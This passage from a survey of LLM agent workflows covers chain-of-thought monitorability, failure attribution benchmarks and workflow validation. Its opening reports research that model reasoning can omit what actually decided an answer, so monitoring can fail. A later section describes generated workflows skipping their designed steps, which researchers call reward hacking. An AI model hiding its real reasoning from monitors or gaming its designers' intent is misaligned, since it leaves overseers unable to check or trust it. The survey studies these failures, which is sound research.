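Some evidence is more encouraging. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, whatever further training they have had. This is compatible with the other findings, because a model may rely on the steps when it writes them and still be able to manage without them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, without using labelled examples or a monitor. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it also helped models that had not been degraded. However, reasoning can predict an output well without describing how the model arrived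 at it.

Whether an account is good also depends on the question it is meant to answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates influence (why a model gave an answer) from process (what steps it took). A chain of thought can list correct algebra but leave out that a hint in the prompt decided which answer the algebra had to reach. As the title says, monitoring can fail even on tasks where the model needs to write down its reasoning.

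### The same limit inside every node

Each node in a workflow is a call to one of these models, so the doubts about a single chain of thought apply to every node's text. If one call in ten leaves out the consideration that decided its output, and the omissions are independent, all five texts in the small workflow will be complete in only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of runs.

Splitting up a task can reduce how much reasoning the model has to write. A model that can solve problems that take a student 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning may need written steps for a two-hour problem. If a workflow divides that problem into six 20-minute sub-tasks, the model can do each one without written steps. The workflow still makes the model write down six intermediate results, which a reader can check, but the reader may see less of the reasoning behind each result.

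Silent reasoning can also make a workflow diagram less accurate. The aggregator in the example receives the question along with the three drafts, so a capable model could ignore the drafts and solve the question again. The trace would look the same whether or not it used the drafts. An aggregator that receives the drafts but not the question is less able to solve it independently, though it may still be able to guess the question from the drafts.

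These concerns are greatest for the newest models. Most of the workflows in published experiments ran on GPT-4o-mini or models of similar strength, which can do far less reasoning than the newest models without writing it out. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Astra in an existing workflow may therefore make the workflow harder to follow, even if its code stays the same.

### Claims of transparency and tests with people

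Papers on generated workflows often list transparency among the benefits without measuring it. *WorkflowGen* (Wei, Wang and Shi, 2026) includes a table comparing its method with three others. Under interpretability, planning from scratch for each request is labelled "Black-box" and WorkflowGen is labelled "Fully transparent and traceable". The researchers chose these labels themselves, and they say in the same section that the paper presents no quantitative experiments.

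*Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper, says in passing that workflows achieve "complete transparency of the reasoning path", which is a similar claim. The benchmark tests whether models can write working workflows from a description, but not whether anyone understands the result. One of the paper's examples counts against the claim. Models had to list the nodes they would use and explain the design before writing the workflow, but GLM-4.6 then used two kinds of node that it hadn't listed, so its description didn't match the workflow. The mismatch is at least easy to find, because a program can compare the listed nodes with those in the workflow.

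In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a workflow display helps people. They recruited 22 people who used AI agents at least weekly and analyzed the results of the 20 who finished. Those participants were aged 18 to 32, and seven of the 20 had recent experience with workflow-automation software. They watched replays of an agent doing office tasks, then judged whether it had done each task correctly.

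In the chat condition, they saw the prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final output. In the workflow condition, they could also open a graph of the steps, inspect the inputs and outputs of each one, and run steps again. Every participant worked under both conditions, in an order that varied. With the graph, they recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57%. They judged the result correctly in 15 of 23 sessions (65%) with the graph and 7 of 23 (30%) without:

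| Task | What went wrong | Chat | With workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt sent relevant and irrelevant articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Catalog books | The prompt left out the separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Record new customer reviews | The agent read the old reviews but didn't filter them out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

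The pattern fits the distinction between steps and the reasoning inside them. The graph helped most when the error was in the structure. For example, one participant noticed two branches for updating sheets where there should have been three. It helped least with the applicant's location, where every step was in place and the mistake was a judgment inside one of them. In the review task, however, four of the six participants who had the graph overlooked a missing connection that was visible in it.

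The graph also did not remove the need for checking. Both participants who looked only at the workflow judged wrongly, as did nine of the ten who looked only at the output. Those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 11 of 13 sessions with the graph and 6 of 10 without it. Participants chose their own approach, so the careful ones may have done better anyway.

The main result could be inflated because every run contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. If the graph made people more suspicious in general, their scores would rise without any gain in understanding. The interviews suggest that suspicion isn't the whole explanation, since most of those who found the structural errors pointed to the workflow. A fairer test would include correct runs and count how often participants wrongly rejected them.

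The chat condition also offered a checklist rather than the agent's chain of thought, so the study doesn't show that a graph is easier to follow than a good explanation in prose. A language model reconstructed each graph from the log of a single agent's run, so the graphs didn't come from a search either. The researchers refined the software on the same tasks they used in the study, and a less careful reconstruction could show an orderly process that the agent didn't follow.

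An earlier study with 12 people, *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025), looked at a different benefit. Users demonstrated a task in a web browser, and the system turned the demonstration into a graph that they could edit. These graphs captured users' preferences better than written prompts or workflows built by hand. The participants had performed the procedure themselves, so the graph must be much easier for them to recognize than one designed by a search.

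### Workflows that skip the designer's steps

A search can also remove the structure that was supposed to make a system readable. Kumar and colleagues gave a strong model a set of pseudo-tools and had it write workflows that use them. On three of eight tasks, the model instead wrote Python programs that used neither the pseudo-tools nor any language model. These programs, some of them hundreds of steps long, extracted facts from the question by matching patterns in the text and then searched for a solution.

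On trip planning, one of the learned programs scored 97% without making any model calls, while the researchers' hand-built workflow scored 21%. Most of the learned programs also did well on new questions. Kumar and colleagues still describe these programs as a kind of reward hacking that can defeat the purpose of interpretability, because the designer expects to see named steps, such as extracting the constraints, and finds none of them.

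Whether this makes the system less transparent depends on the reader. The code calls no model, so it has no hidden reasoning, and a programmer can step through it to see exactly why it gave an answer. For anyone else, hundreds of lines of pattern matching are harder to follow than five named steps. The code may also fail without warning when a question uses unfamiliar wording. The three tasks had inputs regular enough for such shortcuts, and the researchers saw none on murder mysteries and other puzzles told as stories.

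### One review or a new one for each question

A person can review a static workflow once and then use it many times. Wu and colleagues examined 10,803 public templates for the automation platform n8n and found a median of 17 nodes, with eight on the longest path. Reading one such template carefully might take an hour. If it then handles 10,000 requests, that hour averages out to about a third of a second per request. If the system instead designs a new workflow for each request and a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, reviewing all 10,000 takes about 833 hours.

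By reading a generated workflow, a person can learn what it can do, including its possible branches and the instructions for each call, but not what happens inside the calls in any particular run. This knowledge also goes out of date when someone changes a prompt, replaces the backbone model or starts sending different kinds of question.

A design that people can review once isn't necessarily less accurate. Kumar and colleagues compared a ReAct agent, which chose its own steps, with static workflows that they built by hand. Both had the same tools. The static workflows scored higher on 12 of 19 tasks. They averaged 64% and cost $0.70 per 100 questions, while the agent averaged 56% and cost $1.66. The researchers had spent about six weeks improving the static workflows but gave the agent a default prompt, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

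Some per-question systems are easier to review than others. On three of its benchmarks, MAS-Orchestra only chose among four standard methods, so a reviewer can read those methods in advance and then needs to check only a sample of the choices. MAS-Zero also uses fixed blocks, but it writes new sub-tasks and connections for every question, and those are the parts most likely to be wrong. WorkflowGen is designed to reuse more of its earlier work. It reruns a stored workflow when a request is nearly identical to an old one, and rewrites only the variable parts when the request is fairly similar, so a reviewer could concentrate on the changes. If the request is too different, it plans the whole workflow from scratch.

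### What a vote reveals

A vote explains nothing about how the solvers reached their answers, but the split between them gives a rough measure of confidence. Take the earlier set of yes/no questions in which a single call is right with probability 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the rest. A vote of five gets 58% right overall, but its reliability depends heavily on the split:

| Split | Share of questions | Majority is right |
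|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 38% | 78% |
| 4–1 | 36% | 50% |
| 3–2 | 26% | 39% |

A user could accept the unanimous answers and send the others to a person. On this set, that would raise accuracy on the accepted answers from 58% to 78%, but a person would have to answer 62% of the questions.

The measure fails when the solvers share a misconception. If the model is always right on 60% of the questions and always gives the same wrong answer on each of the others, every vote is unanimous and the split can't show which answers are wrong. DyLAN's agents came close to this with GPT-4o, since they usually agreed at once but got almost half of the science questions wrong. A user therefore needs to check how often unanimous answers are right on some labelled questions before relying on the split.

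Workflows with parallel solvers could report how many solvers agreed, but many discard this information. AFlow's Ensemble step returns one solution and no count, so the user can't tell whether five drafts agreed or the model picked one that disagreed with the other four. The drafts are in the trace, and for questions with short answers, a few lines of code could count how many drafts gave each answer and show the split next to the final answer.

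## When a workflow fails, can the faulty step be found?

A trace contains every step of a failed run, so the mistake that caused the failure should be somewhere in it. Researchers call finding that mistake *failure attribution*. The best automatic methods now identify the faulty step in about half of short runs and a third of long ones.

### The decisive error

Suppose a contract lets a customer cancel an order within 14 days of delivery. The customer signed on 3 March and received the goods on 10 March, so the last day to cancel is 24 March. A (made-up) workflow gets this wrong:

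| Step | Agent | Output | Right, given its input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Find the rule and the start date, then add the days | Yes |
| 2 | Extractor | 14 days, starting on 3 March | No |
| 3 | Calculator | 17 March | Yes |
| 4 | Checker | The addition is correct | Yes |
| 5 | Writer | "You can cancel until 17 March" | Yes |

The extractor took the signing date instead of the delivery date. Every later agent worked correctly from the wrong date, so the mistake appears only when someone compares the final answer with the right one.

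Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced automatic failure attribution as a research problem. Their target is the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success:

```
step i qualifies if:  failed(run) = 1  and  failed(run with step i corrected) = 0
decisive error     =  the smallest i that qualifies
```

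The word "earliest" is needed to single out step 2, because correcting step 3 or step 5 to say 24 March would also have fixed the answer.

### Generated and hand-built teams

The same researchers built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs. CaptainAgent, in which a controller model assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of them. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. Both systems worked on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, a similar benchmark of assistant tasks. Experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

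The benchmark came with three ways of asking a language model for the mistake. It can read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it sees an error, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contains the error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, report these results for a model that also knows the right answer to the task:

| Method | Right agent, generated | Right agent, hand-built | Right step, generated | Right step, hand-built |
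|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 61.1% | 50.0% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Step by step | 39.7% | 36.0% | 27.4% | 6.6% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Finding the faulty step looks much easier in the generated teams, but their runs are also much shorter, so a random guess is more likely to be right. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.7 steps for these runs, compared with 51.6 for the hand-built Magentic-One. The best method is 1.4 times as accurate as guessing on the generated runs and 1.6 times as accurate on the hand-built ones. Reading each generated log all at once is less accurate than guessing.

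A second benchmark has runs of more similar length. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs, including 85 from CaptainAgent, which averaged 20.5 model calls, and 91 from Magentic-One, which averaged 29.3. Its main method identified the responsible agent in 67.1% of the CaptainAgent runs and 67.0% of the Magentic-One runs, and the faulty step in 30.6% and 30.8%. So run length probably explains most of the gap in Who&When, and there is little sign that automatically assembled teams are easier or harder to diagnose than hand-built ones.

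The two systems seem to fail at different times. CaptainAgent's decisive errors were spread throughout the run, while Magentic-One's tended to come early, when the orchestrator plans and assigns the work. Early errors are also the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found 8% of early errors, 19% of middle errors and 52% of late errors.

Agent-level scores can overstate how well a method locates a fault, because the method gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picks the wrong one of that agent's many steps. In one later test on 28 Magentic-One runs, the small model Gemma 3 4B named the right agent 17 times but the right step only twice. Knowing the step is usually more useful to someone who has to fix a prompt or a line of code.

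### What kinds of mistake are common?

MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts multi-agent failures by kind. According to the summary of that work in *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks across representative benchmarks, largely because of problems with system design, task decomposition and coordination between agents. The range reflects benchmark difficulty as well as system quality, and a single model might have failed just as often.

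Chen and colleagues counted failures by the role of the responsible agent instead. Agents that deal with the outside world, for example by browsing the web or editing code, caused roughly half of the failures. Websites and files are unpredictable, and an agent can easily send a malformed request or misread a page. Planners and orchestrators caused another 18% to 29%, often by dividing the task badly or choosing the wrong agent for a job.

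### What fuller records add

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the full prompt it received. In the contract example, such a log would show "14 days, starting on 3 March" but not the contract, so a reader couldn't tell whether the extractor misread the document or received one with the wrong date. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone, which also casts some doubt on the benchmark's labels.

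Their benchmark, TraceElephant, records every agent's full input, the calls to tools, and the system's configuration and code. The researchers then removed parts of the record to see how much each one helped a diagnosing agent that could look up individual steps:

| What the diagnosing agent could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| No information about the system and task | 57% | 23% |
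| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% gain in step accuracy, but this figure is relative, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Still, the improvement is easy to get in a workflow, since the program assembles each prompt itself and can save a copy.

Chen and colleagues also tried rerunning parts of the failed runs. Their method selects up to three suspicious steps, restarts the run at each one with instructions to avoid the suspected mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. This gain may be too small to justify the extra runs, especially if the agents' actions have consequences outside the test environment.

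### Methods from 2026

Most of the new methods try to work out which steps depended on which before looking for the error. CHIEF, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, divides a run into sub-tasks and draws a graph of how information moved between them. It writes an acceptance test for each sub-task, then works backward from the end, looking for sub-tasks that fail. It then rules out errors that only passed on an earlier mistake and errors that the agents later corrected.

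*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, a method that starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards. In the contract example, it would trace the date 17 March from the writer back to the calculator and then to the extractor. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work. These two searches produce at most four candidates, and a model judges which of them, if repaired, would have made the run succeed.

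StepFinder uses an embedding model to turn each step into a list of numbers, then scores the steps with a small neural network. It hardly uses a language model. Zhu and colleagues trained it on about 4,200 failed runs, most of them variations that a language model wrote with a deliberate mistake at a known step. StepFinder takes 0.61 seconds per generated run, while the fastest prompting method takes 2.92 seconds.

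These are the results on Who&When when the methods do not know the right answer:

| Method | Right agent, generated | Right agent, hand-built | Right step, generated | Right step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 59.5% | 48.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| StepFinder | – | – | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| CHIEF | 68.8% | 72.4% | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | 66.7% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 32.8% |

EMFA identified the faulty step correctly in two more of the 58 hand-built runs than CHIEF did, and in five or six more of the 126 generated ones. This lead also depends on the model. EMFA did best with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and its step accuracy on the generated runs fell to about 40% with each of three newer models. This suggests that its prompts and rules suit GPT-4o, or this benchmark, unusually well.

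Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their own graph method, DCFA, with six models that were given the correct answer. On average, it found the faulty step in 44.8% of runs from generated workflows and 20.7% of runs from hand-built ones. The best single results were 53.2% and 24.1%.

An older method, FAMAS, has the highest step accuracy on the hand-built runs, at 41.4%. It repeats the task many times and compares the runs statistically. However, it must be given the right answer, and it uses about 432,000 tokens per hand-built run, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. On the short generated runs it scored only 23.8%.

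Narrowing the fault to a few steps may be more realistic than identifying one. StepFinder's top three included the decisive step in 60.3% of the generated runs and 30.5% of the hand-built ones. The first figure is not far above chance if one random guess is right 15% to 19% of the time, as the published baselines suggest, because three different guesses would then be right 45% to 57% of the time. On the hand-built runs, which are long, three guesses would succeed only about 13% of the time, so the shortlist does help there.

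### Asking newer models directly

Newer models can do about as well as these methods without any special procedure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models logs from Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the generated runs and 36% of the hand-built ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46% and 39%. Judging from the percentages, the test covered only 63 generated and 28 hand-built runs, too few to rank the two models on differences this small.

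The five large commercial models found the faulty step in 43% to 52% of the generated runs, while the small open models found it in 8% to 22%. The researchers conclude that performance does not rise consistently with a model's size or capability, but this holds only among the small models.

Their main experiment tested whether the small models' internal activations contain information about the decisive step that is missing from the models' answers. They recorded the activations at each step of a log and trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to recognize the decisive step. The probes found it in 37% to 48% of the generated runs, while the best prompting method found it in only 11% to 24% with the same models.

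The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap" and tried to close it with a method called grafting. Some of a model's attention heads tend to focus on the faulty step, while others have more influence on its written answer. Grafting takes a vote among the heads that focus on the faulty step and feeds the result into the heads that influence the answer. Step accuracy rose to between 22% and 38% on the generated runs.

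The grafting result suggests that the models already contained some useful information. The probe result is harder to interpret, because the researchers trained the probes on labeled runs from the same benchmark. A probe could learn that errors tend to occur at certain points or in messages from certain agents, even if the model contains no information about what went wrong. A classifier given only the step's position and the agent's name would be a useful control.

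### When several steps are to blame

A low score may also mean that the question has no clear answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe a failed search whose result had to be within a five-minute walk. It is unclear whether the orchestrator failed to pass on this condition properly or the web agent ignored it. Even in the contract example, where the plan wasn't wrong, the planner might have prevented the extractor's mistake by writing "use the delivery date".

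The two benchmarks also define the faulty step differently. In Who&When, it is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, while in TraceElephant it is the point at which failure became inevitable. If the checker in the example had the job of comparing the dates with the contract, the faulty step under TraceElephant's definition would be step 4, because the workflow could still have recovered until then. A method that chose step 2 would be marked correct only on Who&When.

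Experts using the same rule don't always agree on which agent or step was at fault. Before discussing their labels, TraceElephant's three annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled their disagreements by discussion, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgments were.

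Some failed runs have no decisive error in the original sense. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a team of agents that had to find the missing character in a short program. A web agent returned incomplete definitions, the orchestrator passed them on, and an assistant later invented a solution. Correcting either of the first two mistakes would have helped but not fully solved the problem. The researchers therefore extend the definition to include the step whose correction reduces the failure most, which they judge to be the invented solution in this case.

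Rerunning a workflow with one step corrected can't always show whether that step caused the failure, because the models may answer differently the second time. If the correction raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%, a single rerun will still fail 40% of the time. Chen and colleagues examined only the next three steps after a correction because many of the systems had deeper design problems and might have failed later anyway.

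Neither benchmark contains workflows found by a search like AFlow's. CaptainAgent's teams are generated, but they keep planning during the run, while AFlow returns a fixed program. AFlow's grade-school math workflow makes only seven to nine calls, five of which are solvers that run in parallel, so finding the fault there should often be simpler. Given the right answer, ordinary code can check whether any solver found it. If one did, a later step introduced the error; otherwise, the cause is probably a shared weakness in the model or the prompt.

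### A chain of thought and a vote

A single chain of thought has no separate agents, but one of its steps can still be wrong. One way to find the faulty step is to cut the text after each step, let the model finish from there several times, and count the right answers. If eight of ten continuations succeed after step 2 but only one of ten after step 3, step 3 probably contains the error. This is easier for pure reasoning than for agents that use tools. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that an agent can't go back and try again after it has sent an email or deleted a file.

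They propose a score that doesn't need any reruns. It compares how likely the model was to take an action before and after reinforcement learning:

```
score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)
```

With β set to 1, an action whose probability doubled gets a score of +0.69, and one whose probability halved gets −0.69. A low score suggests that training taught the model to avoid this kind of step. The researchers report that on Who&When, the score's step accuracy comes close to that of a method trained specifically for failure attribution. Computing the score requires access to both versions of the model, and a mistake that training reinforced could get a high score.

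The definition of a decisive error fits voting least well. When five samples vote 3–2 for the wrong answer, correcting any one of the three wrong samples changes the result, so all three qualify, and none is meaningfully the earliest because they ran independently. At 4–1, no single correction changes the result, so there is no decisive error, although a developer can still look for the mistake in each chain of thought.

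## Can a generated workflow be validated before it is used?

It is hard to find the faulty step after a failure, so developers would rather catch a bad workflow before anyone relies on it. They can use four kinds of check, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

| Check | A workflow that passes... | ...can still |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code | finishes without crashing | return nonsense |
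| Check types and permissions | has the inputs and tools it needs | misjudge those inputs |
| Score it on held-out problems | is usually right on similar problems | fail on other kinds of problem |
| Prove a property | has that property in every run | be wrong about everything else |

### Does the code run, and do its parts fit together?

MAS-Zero automatically checks the code its meta-agent writes for invalid syntax and inconsistent fields. Ke and colleagues found that weak models, such as GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-OSS-20B, often wrote invalid Python and so couldn't serve as the meta-agent.

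A generated workflow may run and still fail at its task. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested MASFactory, a tool that turns written procedures into workflows, on 11 procedures from business and medicine. The tool produced executable workflows for only five of them, and those five solved none of the test cases.

A type check compares what each step needs with what earlier steps provide. In ARTIC, the researchers' own system, every step must declare the data it reads and writes, so a program can check all routes through the workflow before it runs. For example, a medical workflow might retrieve a patient's record only if the risk score is high, but use the record for every patient in a later step, where it would be missing for low-risk patients. Testing only on high-risk patients would miss this mistake, but the type check finds it. A rule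 that the final answer must be a number would also have caught the bug in AFlow's grade-school math workflow, which could return the word "error".

Permissions limit which tools a workflow can use. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel-booking workflow that can't delete files, whatever its model calls return. The workflow could still book the wrong hotel. A search can also apply constraints while it generates candidate workflows. According to *RobustFlow*, the MermaidFlow method does this by evolving workflows in a restricted graph language.

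### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a search produces 20 workflows that are all right 80% of the time, and scores each of them on 50 problems. A single score will typically be 5 or 6 points too high or too low. The search keeps the highest of the 20, which is about 90% if the workflows' errors are independent:

```
typical error of one score  = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50)  = 5.7 points
expected best of 20 scores  ≈ 80 + 1.87 × 5.7    ≈ 90%
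```

(The 1.87 is how many standard deviations the highest of 20 random draws lies above the average.) The winner is no better than the other 19, but its score is ten points too high.

In practice, a search usually tests all its candidates on the same problems, and they fail many of the same ones. Their scores then rise and fall together, which leaves less room for one of them to stand out by luck:

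| Correlation between the workflows' scores | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 85% |
| 1 | 80% |

The score can be too high even with a correlation of 1. If the 50 problems happen to be easy, all 20 workflows might score 86% and look better than they are, even though the search hasn't picked one that got lucky.

AFlow's five runs per candidate average out some of the model's randomness, but not the luck of which problems are in the set. If both contribute equally to the variance of a single score, the typical error changes as follows:

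| Test | Attempts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 problems, once each | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 50 problems, five times each | 250 | 4.4 points |
| 50 problems, any number of times | – | at least 4.0 points |
| 250 problems, once each | 250 | 2.5 points |

Testing on new problems therefore helps more than repeating runs on the same ones, if enough labeled problems are available. If the chosen problems happen to be easier or harder for all candidates equally, the ranking doesn't change, but some problems will suit one workflow better than another.

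Testing the selected workflow once, on problems the search did not use, avoids the bias that comes from picking the highest score. With 400 such problems and an accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about two percentage points. The bias returns if the developers dislike the result, resume the search and test another candidate on the same problems.

A score can also be wrong because the program that assigns it is flawed. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a case in which a benchmark rewarded a program that violated the task's stated acceptance condition. The paper's system, which examines completed runs and collects evidence for or against each claim, saved a counterexample that anyone can run. Accuracy scores also miss other changes in behavior, such as a workflow becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests.

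### Two failures of validation in ADAS

Ke and colleagues used ADAS with GPT-4o to design a workflow for the AIME24 math competition. The design selected using the validation set scored 0% on the test set. They take this as a sign that methods based on validation sets are unreliable, but their validation set had only six problems.

A single chain of thought from GPT-4o solved two of the 24 test problems, or about 8%. A design with that accuracy would get all six validation problems wrong 59% of the time. But among 30 such designs, the number ADAS normally tries, there is a 93% chance that at least one would solve two or more of the six, if their errors were independent. The search would then report a validation score of at least 33% for a design that is no better than the others.

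A design that is right 8% of the time scores zero on 24 problems about 12% of the time, so the test result could also be bad luck. But Ke and colleagues repeated their experiments three times, and if ADAS scored zero each time, a defect such as answers in the wrong format is a more likely cause.

When Jwalapuram and colleagues ran ADAS with GPT-5 on GPQA-Diamond using several random seeds, validation accuracy often peaked early and then fell. They conclude that the gains came from lucky iterations rather than better designs.

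A fall in score after the peak is weak evidence by itself, because no later score can exceed the peak. The timing of the peak is more informative, because if ADAS were learning from its archive, the best designs should usually come late in the search. With only 32 validation problems, the typical error at 80% accuracy is seven points, which is enough to create a false peak or hide a real improvement of a few points.

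### When the wording changes the workflow

Testing a workflow helps only if users get that same workflow. A system that generates a new workflow for every request may produce a different one when the request is reworded. *RobustFlow* measures how often this happens, using 1,255 tasks from six benchmarks and five altered versions of each instruction. One version is a paraphrase, one adds requirements, and three randomly insert, delete, replace or swap words while protecting the essential parts. The heaviest of these three affects 60% to 80% of the words.

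To compare two workflows, the researchers first pair up steps with similar descriptions, then calculate a score between 0 and 1:

```
precision = matches / total in the new workflow
recall    = matches / total in the original workflow
score     = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The matches for the node score are the largest set of paired steps that appear in the same order in both workflows. The matches for the graph score are pairs of steps in which one leads to the other, directly or through other steps. For example, the original instruction might produce plan → solve → check → format, and a paraphrase might produce plan → check → solve → format. At most three of the four steps appear in the same order in both workflows, so the node score is 0.75. Five of the six relations between steps are the same, so the graph score is 0.83.

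The averages over both scores and all benchmarks were:

| Change to the instruction | AFlow | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Added requirements | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Light noise | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Moderate noise | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Heavy noise | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Even with identical instructions and a temperature of 0, AFlow's workflows differ so much between runs that they score only 0.60 (first row). Paraphrasing the instructions lowers the score to 0.49, so much of the inconsistency occurs even without a change in wording. Under heavy noise, AFlow's workflows become more alike, perhaps because it falls back on a generic design when the instruction is garbled. ScoreFlow designs a workflow for each question, so it depends more on the wording and gets steadily less consistent as the noise increases.

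AFlow's low score is a problem mainly for someone who repeats the search and expects the old validation to apply, since users can keep the workflow they tested. An added requirement, such as a memory limit, may also justify some of the differences between workflows. The metric compares structures, so two workflows can get a low score even if they always give the same answers.

RobustFlow is trained in two stages. First, the model learns to produce the same workflow for every version of an instruction. Then it generates several workflows for each version, and the researchers pool them, run them and rank them by

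```
quality + λ × (share of the pool with the same structure)
```

Workflows are ranked first by quality, and the second term, which favors more common structures, is meant only to break ties. For example, if two workflows in a pool of 24 are equally accurate, but one structure appears ten times and the other twice, the more common one becomes the preferred example for all versions of the instruction. Lower-ranked workflows become examples to avoid, and the process repeats with the improved model.

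Making workflows more consistent lowers accuracy somewhat. On the Python benchmark MBPP, the full method solved 81.9% of problems, with node and graph consistency scores of 0.88 and 0.85. Replacing the second stage with training on accuracy alone raised the success rate to 86.8% but lowered the consistency scores to 0.49 and 0.53. A generator can therefore improve on its benchmark while becoming less predictable, which makes tests on a sample of its workflows less informative.

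### Turning written procedures into workflows

Even a fixed workflow can give different results on the same input. Xu, Guo and colleagues tested this with ARTIC, which compiles a written procedure into a Python script. The script determines which step comes next and passes each step only the data that step has declared, but language-model agents still carry out the steps.

One procedure decides whether a patient belongs in a program for complex care or one for chronic disease. It sends patients to complex care if they have a high risk score *or* a recent acute episode. An agent that follows the written procedure may read the "or" as "and", or rely on the wrong document among many. ARTIC splits the decision into smaller steps and builds the "or" into the workflow's structure.

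The researchers ran the compiled workflow and the original text ten times on each of 25 cases. A run passed if its final output satisfied the benchmark's own check. To measure reliability, they used pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same case all pass. If a case passed x of its ten runs, its value is

```
pass^k = C(x, k) / C(10, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A case that passed nine of ten runs counts as 0.9 for k = 1, 0.8 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 10.

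At k = 10, the compiled workflow scored about 72% and the text 16%, meaning that 18 of the 25 cases passed all ten runs with the workflow and four did with the text. The pass rates for a single run were about 88% and 51%. If every case had an independent 88% chance of passing each run, only 28% would pass all ten. The workflow's failures were instead confined to seven cases, which a developer can examine individually.

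Across all 11 procedures and three executing models, the compiled workflows solved an average of 84% of cases and the text versions 56%. Code alone doesn't explain the gain, because a coding agent's direct Python translation of the medical procedure solved only 8% to 12% of the cases.

A workflow can also be consistently wrong. On a warehouse-inspection procedure, the compiled version solved 50% of cases with each of the three models, while Qwen3-235B following the written procedure solved 80%. The identical scores suggest that the compiled code contains a mistake that switching models cannot fix.

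ARTIC looks for such mistakes by simulating cases before a workflow is used. In one compiled workflow, a step checked whether a referral existed but not whether it came from someone entitled to make it. The system invented a referral from an unqualified person, and language models worked through the case once with the original text and once with the compiled workflow. The two simulations gave different results, which pointed to the missing condition. In an ablation on the medical procedure, removing these simulations lowered the score from 88% to 80%, or two cases out of 25. Removing the other model-based checks as well lowered it to 72%.

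These results support explicit structure but not automatic search, because people wrote the procedures that ARTIC had to preserve, whereas ADAS and AFlow have to generate their own.

### Judging a design or its steps

Judging a workflow from its design alone would avoid the computation needed to run it many times. *MAS-Loop* (2026) tested this with MAS-JudgeRM, a small model trained to evaluate multi-agent systems. Given only the design, MAS-JudgeRM did worse on BrowseComp-Plus than all three general language models used as judges. Given a record of the run as well, it scored 22.6%, slightly above the 20.8% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the same information. *MAS-Loop* concludes that a list of roles, tools and connections gives little evidence of how a system will behave. Judging with the run record took about four times as many tokens as judging from the design alone.

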